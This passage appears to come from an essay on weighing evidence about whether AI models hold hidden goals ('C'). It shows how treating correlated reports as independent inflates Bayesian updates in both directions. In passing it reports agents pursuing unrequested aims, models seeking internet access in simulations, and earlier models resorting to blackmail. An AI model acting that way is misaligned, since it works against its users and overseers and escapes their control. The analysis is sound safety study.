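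Treating related reports as independent can greatly inflate the probability of C. Consider five alarming reports: the Hugging Face attack, the UK institute's test, the simulation incidents, the actions on real websites and the experimental coding model. Suppose each would have a Bayes factor of 2 on its own. Multiplying them gives 32, which raises the first reader's probability for C from 0.67 to 0.98. But all five involve language models trained by broadly similar methods, and most involve an agent pursuing a supplied task too hard. If the first report has a factor of 2 and each later one multiplies it by only 1.1, the total is 2.9 and the probability of C rises to 0.85. Even this is generous, since several of the reports probably deserve a factor near 1 on their own.

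Anthropic's four simulation incidents are closer to one incident with four instances than to four separate discoveries, because the same partner built all four evaluations and Claude had the same false information each time about being offline. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other cases as severe. This search is useful because a list of incidents leaves out the runs in which nothing happened. But it provides limited reassurance, since a search for internet access would miss goals that a model pursued offline, and the review relied partly on Claude judging Claude models.

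Critics of C can make the same mistake with five pieces of reassuring evidence: friendly everyday conversations, the end of blackmail in newer models, the large search, and METR's two low-risk verdicts, from 2025 and 2026. If each one halves the odds on C, the first reader's probability falls from 0.67 to 0.06. If only the first halves the odds and each of the others divides them by 1.1, it falls to 0.41.

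That too exaggerates their force. E already includes most of the evidence friendly conversations can provide. The blackmail stopped after Anthropic had studied that behaviour and worked to remove it, so its absence partly reflects attention to the test. The two METR verdicts concerned the same developer, and both depended on limited capability, which is no evidence about goals. These arguments also use past models as evidence more than once. METR cited experience with earlier models in 2025, and Anthropic's 2026 report cites experience with its own earlier models as a reason to think severe hidden misalignment unlikely. If a flaw in testing let one model's goals go unnoticed, the same flaw could hide the next model's goals, and each clean record would then make the next one look better than it should.

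Defenders of C can also count an observation twice without adding any new reports. When agents show unrequested aims, the probability of the explanation that earlier models had the wrong kind of training rises from 0.33 to 0.53, and the probability of C may rise too. A defender who raises C because of the agents, and then again because "the training explanation has been confirmed", has counted the same observation twice. The Bayes factor of 0.5 / 0.3 in the earlier calculation already includes what the three explanations predicted.

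Each additional report of the same type will therefore change a careful reader's confidence less. The post compares this to medical testing, where someone who tests positive for COVID-19 on a rapid test learns more from a laboratory PCR test, or at least another brand of rapid test, than from repeating the same one. The equivalent for C would be to test agents from a different developer, trained by a substantially different method and given tasks that they can complete honestly. If those agents also pursued aims that neither their users nor their training had given them, broken tasks and shared methods could no longer explain the behavior.
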